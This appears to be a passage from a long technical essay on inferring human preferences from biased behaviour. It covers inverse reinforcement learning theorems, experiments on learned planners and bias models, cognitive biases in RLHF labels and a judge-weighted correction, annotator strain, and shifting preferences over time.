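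Some assumptions are so weak that hardly anyone would object to them. Evans and colleagues built a learner whose hypotheses included only people who tend to choose what they value, perhaps with too much weight on the present. This excluded the reversed planner, so the theorem didn't stop the learner from inferring a preference for the cafe. It is hard to find assumptions that are strong enough to identify a person's preferences but don't misdescribe her.

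Information about how a person reaches a decision can help a learner infer the person's bias. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that she had estimated her chances from her cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards.

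We could also ask Alice, but her answer is another piece of behaviour, and it helps only if we assume she is usually honest and knows what she wants. An AI judge that can recognise a faulty argument is another possible source of outside information.

Psychology can supply assumptions about the planner. One approach, *resource rationality*, treats people as making good use of limited time and computation. Suppose a shopper has found an acceptable phone. Looking at another would take effort equivalent to 1 unit of value, and has a 20% chance of turning up a phone that is 3 units better. The expected gain is 0.6 units, less than the effort, so she sensibly stops looking. A learner that uses this assumption won't infer that she prefers her phone to all the others in the shop. It can also rule out the reversed planner, which doesn't make good use of time or computation.

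But the learner would have to know how heavily she weighs effort. If the effort counted for 10 units against a possible improvement worth 30, she would stop at the same point, so the learner can infer only the ratio from her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the approach can solve the general problem. In theory, it could explain many biases as good use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

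### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer an unknown bias with only a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, then added one of two assumptions, either that the learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. In the first method, the network learned to imitate the person on tasks with known rewards. The researchers then froze the network and adjusted the rewards on each new task until its policy matched the person's behaviour. In the second method, the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal planners. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

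They tested both methods on 12 simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids, using 8,000 demonstrations for each person. Six people each fit a different description: optimal, naive about their present bias, sophisticated about it, short-sighted, overconfident, or underconfident. The other six matched them but also made Boltzmann errors. The table gives the true reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

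| Method | All 12 people | Optimal | Naive with Boltzmann errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 52.8 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 98.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 86.4 | 88.5 | 75.8 |
| Same, without first imitating optimal planners | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
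| Exact planning formula, near-optimal choices assumed | 71.9 | 98.1 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one when every method used a neural network. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For the optimal person, replacing the network with an exact planning formula raised the score to 98.1%. For the other five people who made no random errors, the exact formula also scored higher than the planner learned from known rewards, even though the formula did not model their biases.

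Their conclusion is too pessimistic for people who make random errors. Here the exact formula scored as low as 8.7%, and it averaged well below either learned planner over all 12 people. A formula that allowed for each person's level of noise might have done better, but the group didn't report one.

The fifth row illustrates the impossibility argument. Without the initial training on optimal planners, the learner recovered almost nothing about people's rewards. Yet on new grids it predicted the optimal person's next action 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with this training. Its planner and reward together predicted behaviour well, but the reward was useless on its own. A developer who compared the two versions by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about rewards.

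Both methods also assume that people have the same bias across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. A developer could learn how someone plans from games with known scores, but that person might plan their savings quite differently. The experiments involved no real people, so they don't show how often such differences would matter.

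### What irrational choices reveal

Biases can also make a person's preferences easier to infer if the learner models them correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people. A rational person values each state by the *Bellman equation*:

V(state) = maximum over actions of the average of (reward + gamma × V(next state))

The group modelled eight biases at various strengths, each changing one part of the equation. Boltzmann choice replaces the maximum with a noisy version. Optimism raises the probabilities of good outcomes, and an illusion of control makes the most likely outcome seem even more likely. Prospect bias changes the reward, and short-sightedness lowers gamma or leaves out everything beyond a few steps.

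In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew each person's exact bias used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person. Optimism was the most informative bias. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

A bias helps a learner infer preferences when it makes people with different preferences behave differently. In one grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a smaller one is closer. A rational person goes around the hole to the large reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so a learner can't tell from her route which value it has. A person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0.

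Random errors can help for the same reason, since their frequency depends on the size of the reward gap. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a learner can infer nothing about which reward function a rational person has from her behaviour, but can identify a Boltzmann chooser's reward function exactly.

They found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. This rose to 44% for a driver who planned five steps ahead and 50% for one who planned three. The short-sighted drivers overtook the car in front by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way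 with all four reward functions.

These benefits depend on modelling the bias correctly. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In the grid with the hole, for example, it observed a short-sighted person taking the smaller reward and inferred that this reward was nearly as good as the large one.

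Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough for the learner to beat the Boltzmann assumption by a wide margin. The learner also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low gamma and a limited number of planning steps, than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. This favours using an approximate psychological model over the default, if the model has roughly the right bias. Real people have several biases at once, but no simulated person had more than one.

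### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the effect can be very large. Their theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error.

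In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer which end she prefers. She prefers points near 0 and behaves almost exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval at 1. If the learner sees her choose 1, it infers that she prefers the high end.

This example is very contrived. The interval has to be so narrow that the person almost never picks a point in it. Otherwise, her behaviour would differ noticeably from the model. A choice of 1 counts as likely in the theorem only because no other single point is more likely. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are unlikely in practice.

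They also proved a more encouraging result. On average over possible datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. If the theorem's two conditions hold, halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

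One condition is that only one reward function fits the data best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with curvature at least c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make her switch back. Many natural kinds of behaviour satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give an exception, a grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

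The bound can also be loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with beta equal to 1, c is about 0.045 if the reward gap can be as large as 3, so the limit on the squared error is at least 44 times the divergence. Even a bounded error can reverse a ranking, as it did when annotators overrated response B in the example near the start.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grids and in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning to play. They also collected games from ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the test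 was fairly easy, because the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and its model of the player moved directly towards the right answer.

### Errors that the Boltzmann model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors in a choice model are tolerable under two standards, assuming the learner has unlimited data. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to lead to the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

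The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whenever, in every situation, the person chooses the best action more often than any other and every action at least occasionally. Her errors don't have to follow the exponential formula. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes to work 40% of the time, the worst 35% and the middle one 25%. A learner using the Boltzmann model would identify the best route, although it would rank the worst route above the middle one. The model meets the stricter standard only if the learner gets nothing wrong except beta.

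The *optimality model*, which assumes people never make mistakes, tolerates no errors under either standard. In the same example, a learner using it would conclude that all three routes are equally good because the person sometimes takes each one. A third common model, *maximal causal entropy*, assumes that people trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour. Skalse and Abate place its tolerance between those of the other two. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates an error only in the weight on randomness, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports.

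This explains why random label flips did little damage in the first example, while the bias towards B did a lot. Most annotators still chose the better response despite the flips, but the bias led most of them to choose the worse one, and no value of beta can correct that. The refused bet and the donut are similar cases, if we accept that the person really wants the bet and the meal.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 can pay 9,500 now to receive 10,000 at the next step. She is indifferent, because the later 10,000 is worth 9,500 to her now. A learner that assumes 0.96 calculates that the offer is worth 100 to her. It then has to explain her indifference by inferring that she dislikes the transaction by 100 units, which may be far more than any real difference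 between her other options.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2022 they had expected it to lead to one. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. Even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of errors about the effects of actions. Their 2025 proof, illustrated by the gym membership, shows a related problem under other discount curves, even for a learner that knows the right curve.

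They also proved that, in the Boltzmann model and any other model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to almost the largest possible distance between reward functions. For example, if beta is 1, a person who values A 0.001 more than B chooses A 50.025% of the time, while a person with the opposite preference, who values A 0.001 less than B, chooses it 49.975% of the time.

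This last result may be less serious than it sounds. A person who values A and B almost equally loses only 0.001 if the assistant picks the wrong one. The distance measure doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it rescales every reward function to the same size. The mistake would matter more if an assistant used the inferred preference in a new setting with higher stakes.

Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues mainly about which cases to worry about. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which rules out much of the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards, since doubling every reward changes that difference without changing what the person wants. But their theorems concern the absence of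 guarantees, and they don't estimate how often large errors occur. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some problems, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

Ordinary RLHF avoids the discount factor problem because an annotator compares two complete responses. For a single pair, the learner only needs annotators to choose the better response more than half the time, although the labels alone don't show whether they do.

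## Reasoning fallacies in labels and a reward model that discounts them

On some questions, most people predictably choose the worse answer. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They judge which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rating a combination as more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

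*Base-rate neglect* is the tendency to ignore how common something is. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 200, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 2,000 people, the test correctly flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flags about 100 of the 1,990 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of being ill. People who overlook how rare the disease is may conclude that this person is probably ill.

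People who commit the *sunk-cost fallacy* continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. A company that has put $9 million into a product should abandon it if finishing would cost another $2 million and bring in only $1 million, but its managers may feel that stopping would waste the $9 million. Anchoring, which shifted what students would pay for a keyboard, can also distort judgements of fact. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who fixes on a first diagnosis of asthma and discounts later evidence of heart failure.

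Annotators who make these mistakes may prefer a fallacious answer to a sound one. If 75% of them prefer the fallacious answer, a learner with beta = 1 assigns it a score log(75 / 25) = 1.10 higher than the sound answer's.

### How language models acquire biases

Biased labels are only one possible source of a language model's biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for the decoy effect and two other biases before and after *instruction tuning*, which is further training on example requests and answers. In the *certainty effect*, people choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though the second choice only divides both probabilities by four. In *belief bias*, people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, they may accept the invalid argument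 that some diamonds are transparent because all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent.

The group scored each bias by how much more often a model chose the expected option when the question contained the element that triggers the bias. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 0.00 | 0.04 |
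| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained only | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained only | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Both biases were stronger after tuning in all three families. The decoy results were mixed. After tuning, T5's score rose when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and fell when it favoured the expensive one. The low scores before tuning are hard to interpret, because a model that guesses at random also scores 0. Tuning may have taught the models to answer the questions, and so revealed biases they already had.

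Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this possibility by tuning two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of the same two instruction datasets. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in every tuned model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a separation score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping, where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are perfectly separate. The pattern recurred in tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

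A score of 0.104 is still low, so although pretraining explains the biases better than instruction data does, it doesn't explain them well. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for part of the difference. The experiment swapped example answers, not human comparisons, so it doesn't measure what RLHF adds. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers preliminary evidence that another bias, a preference for options with a higher relative reward, can appear without fine-tuning or human feedback.

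Research on moral decisions points the other way. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with people and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call.

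*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) also describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chatbot training can create biases that people don't have, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. Maier concluded that developers can't detect such biases by asking people how good the responses are. An annotator who sees only one version of the roommate question can't know that the model would also say "no" to the other.

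Correcting the labels would therefore remove only some of these biases, and the evidence doesn't show how many.

### A separate beta for each label

Horter and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of fallacies on the reward model. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, then estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. This estimate sets a separate rationality parameter for that label:

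beta = logistic(k × (theta − D))

loss = −log logistic(beta × (score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response))

Beta is one half when D equals theta, and k sets how sharply beta falls as D rises. With theta at 0.40 and k at 30, the values used for the larger of the two datasets, beta is 0.95 for a label with a D of 0.3 and 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5.

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions with known answers, covering eight biases that include all four fallacies above. The larger, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which used 30,000 tests to look for 30 biases in 20 language models. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because it is a social bias, and cut the choices for every question in both datasets to one sound answer and one biased answer.

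The group simulated annotators by giving each training question three labels favoring the biased answer and one favoring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the sound answer to new questions.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
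| Same beta for every label | about 1.8% | 9–10% |
| Beta set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the BRU model did no better than chance. Its lead over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant either, since the test had only 21 questions. The improvement was clear on the CogBias test, which had 2,900 questions. A second model, Qwen3-8B, also improved on CogBias, from 45.8% to 60.0%. The training had no significant effect on Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

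### How one sound label can outweigh three biased ones

For a single question, let g be the score of the sound answer minus the score of the biased one. One label, with a beta of s, favours the sound answer. Three labels, each with a beta of b, favour the biased answer. Their total loss is

loss = −log logistic(s × g) − 3 × log logistic(−b × g)

This curve has only one lowest point. The learner therefore ranks the sound answer first exactly when the loss falls as g rises from 0. The slope at that point is

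slope at g = 0: (3b − s) / 2

which is negative only if b is less than a third of s. With five biased labels for each sound one, b would have to be less than a fifth of s.

If all four labels have the same beta, b can't be less than a third of s. The lowest point is then at

g = −log(3) / beta

which is −1.10 when beta is 1 and −11 when beta is 0.1. Lowering every beta equally keeps the biased answer first and increases its lead, because the learner needs a larger reward gap to explain the same 75% majority if it assumes that people are less sensitive to reward. This is why the models that Horter and colleagues trained with beta fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all failed. Assigning random betas failed too, since on average these are the same for sound and biased labels.

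The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. If it gave every label on the Linda problem a low beta, it would also discount the annotator who knew enough statistics to answer correctly. On BRU, a version that reflected only how likely the question was to trigger a bias scored 9.4%, compared with 54.6% for a version that reflected only the chosen answer.

On CogBias, the judge decided which of the two answers was more biased, so its two probabilities add up to 1. The next table shows the results of different estimates, with theta at 0.40, k at 30 and three biased labels for each sound one.

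| D for the sound answer | D for the biased answer | Beta of the sound label | Beta of each biased label | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.953 | 0.0001 | sound |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.083 | 0.027 | sound |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.063 | 0.036 | biased |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.500 | biased |

The correction works if the judge favours the right answer even slightly, but it makes matters worse if the judge favours the wrong one. We should therefore expect it to succeed almost completely on biases that the judge recognises and fail almost completely on the rest, and the results fit this. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, training with its betas raised the score by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed beta. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

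Horter and colleagues find it encouraging that a poor judge did no harm, but the models trained with a fixed beta averaged about 1.8%, which left little room for results to get worse. They also added noise to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that helpful changes to beta still outweighed harmful ones on average. For this test, they only recalculated the betas and didn't train new models.

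A low beta makes a biased label count for less but doesn't correct it. If all four labels favoured the biased answer, the reward model would still rank that answer first for any beta above 0, unless it had learned from other questions to rank it lower.

### From test questions to real labels

The results of these experiments seem to depend mostly on the judge. After calibration, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of CogBias validation pairs, while the trained model scored 67.6%. A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, reached 98% on BRU. A developer with such a judge could ignore the human labels and train directly on the judge's choices. Horter and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show that the labels added anything useful.

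For each bias in CogBias, the group also checked the judge against 20 examples with known answers and reversed its estimates if they tended to point the wrong way. They chose theta and k for CogBias based on how well the reward model separated sound answers from biased ones on a validation set. This is far less work than relabelling a whole dataset, but someone has to list the biases and supply correct examples of each. The information about which choices are mistakes therefore came from outside the choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

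Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, and when an annotator chooses between two condolence letters, the label doesn't identify any bias behind the choice. Even some CogBias questions have no factually correct answer. In an anchoring test that Itzhak and colleagues describe, the reader first answers whether they intend to allocate more than 74% for some purpose, and then how much to allocate. The sound answer in CogBias is the option that scores as least biased on the dataset's own measure.

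Real labels may also be harder to judge. A person who is swayed by an anchor might still write a sensible reason for the choice, and the judge is a language model with its own biases. In Wu's experiment, some models accepted a swapped choice as their own, which is another reason to test a judge before relying on it.

Evidence that the training carries over to new material is limited. Horter and colleagues tested the BRU-trained model on 100 anchoring questions from CogBias. It chose the sound answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement was statistically significant, but the score was still below 50%.

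### Paternalism

Discounting a label means overruling the person who gave it. Horter and colleagues admit that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people who have little time, but a language model doesn't face the same limits. Its users, they say, may also accept a biased answer without questioning it.

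This reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the error is mathematical and most annotators would probably accept the correction once they understood it. It is weaker for other biases in the dataset. CogBias includes loss aversion, for example, but a person who avoids a loss may be right that it would hurt. Someone who finishes an unprofitable project may be keeping a promise. The experiments show how people tend to choose, but they don't establish that a particular annotator made a mistake.

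Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make the broader objection that correcting a bias requires someone to decide what the unbiased choice would be, which is often a value judgement. Their example is a self-driving car that is about to hit a group of pedestrians and could turn and hit one person instead. A car with a bias towards inaction keeps going, but removing the bias doesn't make the car neutral, because turning is a moral choice too. They also argue that many biases are useful in some circumstances, so nobody can settle once and for all which ones to keep.

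Their argument is about the behaviour of language models in general and includes no test of label correction. The conjunction fallacy is still an error, but the argument is a reason not to treat 29 different biases alike. A developer could partly meet the objection by showing annotators the judge's reasons and letting them revise their labels. The experiment could not test this because its annotators were simulated.

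### Annotators under strain

A judge that reads only the text can't detect the annotator's state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions or distressing material could change what annotators prefer. They hypothesise that people under sustained strain favour responses that immediately comfort and validate the user and put off practical advice.

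They model this with a simple average. If a share f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by delta, then

overall probability = usual probability + f × delta

With the illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for delta, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting response, and the learner scores that response 0.12 higher. If eta is 0.1 and the starting model produces both responses equally often, the trained policy produces the comforting one 77% of the time.

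Annotators who share an employer and a schedule may also be under strain at the same time. Their labels then provide less information than the same number of independent labels would, although the average shift is unchanged. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

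Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run on any chatbot. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and messages on the border between needing support and needing a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt and measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating sentences to redirecting ones. If strain has affected the labels, the comforting pattern should be strong for distressed users and weak for neutral requests. Training for a generally warm tone should affect all four groups about equally.

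They report no results from real data, but they plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to check whether their measurements are reliable. Even a positive result wouldn't show that annotators' strain was the cause, since a company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort distressed users. Public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot responses. To test the cause, researchers would need companies' records of what each annotator saw and chose over time, or an experiment that compares people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

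## Preferences that shift over weeks

An annotator under strain may judge as usual again after a rest. Other changes in what people want last for weeks or never reverse, and these break the static-preference assumption. Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 75% of the time in January and 25% of the time in June. A learner that pools equal numbers of labels from both months will infer that the two responses are equally good, even though annotators favored A in January and B in June.

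### How preferences change

The causes of such shifts differ in whether the later choice is a better guide to what a person wants.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | New information changes which option serves a person's aims | A cook rejects a recipe after finding out that a guest is allergic to nuts |
| Reflection | Thinking changes the aims themselves | After judging many cases, someone decides that a patient's drinking shouldn't count against him |
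| Fatigue | Effort falls until the person rests | Late in a session, an annotator reads only the first paragraph |
| Habit | Past use strengthens present desire | Someone who talks to an assistant every evening misses it when it is offline |
| Adaptation | A repeated pleasure or pain feels weaker | An assistant's jokes stop being funny after a week |
| Mere exposure | Familiarity alone increases liking | A listener warms to a song that the radio keeps playing |

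Mere exposure can have a strong effect on preferences. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), which applies such effects to recommendation systems, cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised people's ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

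A rater's standards can also change while her aims stay the same. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who rate a learning agent in real time first reward it for trying and later expect it to succeed, so the same behaviour earns a good score early and a bad one later. Its evidence is a plot showing that similar clips often received different ratings on the longer tasks. Random error could produce the same plot, so it doesn't establish that standards rose. If standards rose equally for all behaviour, comparisons between clips from the same few minutes would be unaffected, but raw ratings would fall.

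### Habit and projection bias

Economists model habit by letting the reward for an activity depend on how much of it a person has done before. In a simple version, with invented numbers, s is the strength of someone's coffee habit, from 0 to 1. It changes each day by the rule

next s = 0.9 × s + 0.1 if she drinks coffee

next s = 0.9 × s if she doesn't

and her rewards are

coffee: 0.5 − s

no coffee: −2.5 × s

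The habit makes coffee less enjoyable and going without it much more unpleasant. The last column of the table assumes that she follows the Boltzmann model with beta at 1 and considers only today's rewards.

| Habit, s | Coffee | No coffee | Gap | Chooses coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2 | 88% |

Her choices reveal only the gap between having coffee and going without it, which quadruples while her enjoyment of coffee falls below zero. A learner that assumes fixed rewards and observes her at the end estimates that coffee is worth 2 units to her, and an assistant that kept her supplied would leave her at −0.5 a day. If she stopped, she would lose 2.5 units on the first day and about 25 in total while the habit faded, and then she would be at 0. Since she loses 0.5 every day if she continues, stopping would leave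 her better off overall after about 50 days.

She may fail to see this because of *projection bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much one's own tastes will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, model it as a weighted average:

predicted reward = (1 − alpha) × reward with the future habit + alpha × reward with today's habit

If alpha is 0, she predicts her future tastes correctly, and if it is 1, she expects them never to change. With alpha at 0.5 and no habit yet, she predicts that coffee will bring her a reward of 0.5 − s / 2, which never falls below 0, so daily coffee looks harmless. Its real reward is negative by the eighth day. Once the habit is complete, she predicts that going without coffee will bring −1.25 per day even after the habit has faded, although the real reward would then be 0. That seems worse than the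 −0.5 per day she gets by continuing to drink it, so she never stops.

Loewenstein and colleagues show that, when people form habits, this bias leads them to consume too much early in life and later to save less than they had planned. Present bias can also lead to overconsumption, but it does so by making people give the future too little weight. The coffee drinker could weigh every day equally and still choose badly, because she mispredicts what the later days will be like. One remedy for present bias is to ask people in advance what they will want next week. Such mispredictions limit that remedy, since people's answers lean towards what they want today.

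### Repeated choices about kidneys

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral choices vary over several days. Each question described two hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant and past violent crimes.

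Participants took up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session contained 60 questions and took about 22 minutes. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

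For each repeated question, the group counted how often a person gave an answer other than their most common one. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the question, and was higher when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do this about 34% of the time over three sessions. That is less than 50% because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

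These changed answers don't show that anyone's preferences changed. A person with fixed preferences who follows the Boltzmann model picks the patient she ranks lower 6% of the time if the reward gap is 2.75, and 20% of the time if it is 1.39. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. But they measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were in a Bradley-Terry model, which also predicts more changes when scores are close. The finding is evidence against errors that are equally common on every question, but it is consistent with the standard model of noise.

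The better evidence for change comes from models of how people decided. The group fitted a logistic model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart. Sixty answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two fitted models would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, but this imprecision alone wouldn't grow with the time between sessions. The correlation between agreement and time was small, at −0.12. It was also calculated across all participants, so it may reflect less consistent people taking longer breaks.

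The repeated questions would allow a sharper test of whether people's values are changing or they are erring randomly around fixed preferences. Random errors should produce contradictions as often within a session as between sessions, but if values are changing, contradictions should be more common between sessions, and most common between those furthest apart. The 6 to 20% figure combines within-session and between-session contradictions.

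### Unstable people and prediction errors

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were. This put 147 people in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both. The other 104 were in the more stable half on only one.

People with stable answers came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both measures considered many facts in every session and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. The researchers report that the total shift in these people's weights increased strongly from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But this measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can only rise, even for someone whose fitted weights vary only by chance.

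The instability made people harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, though this model predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

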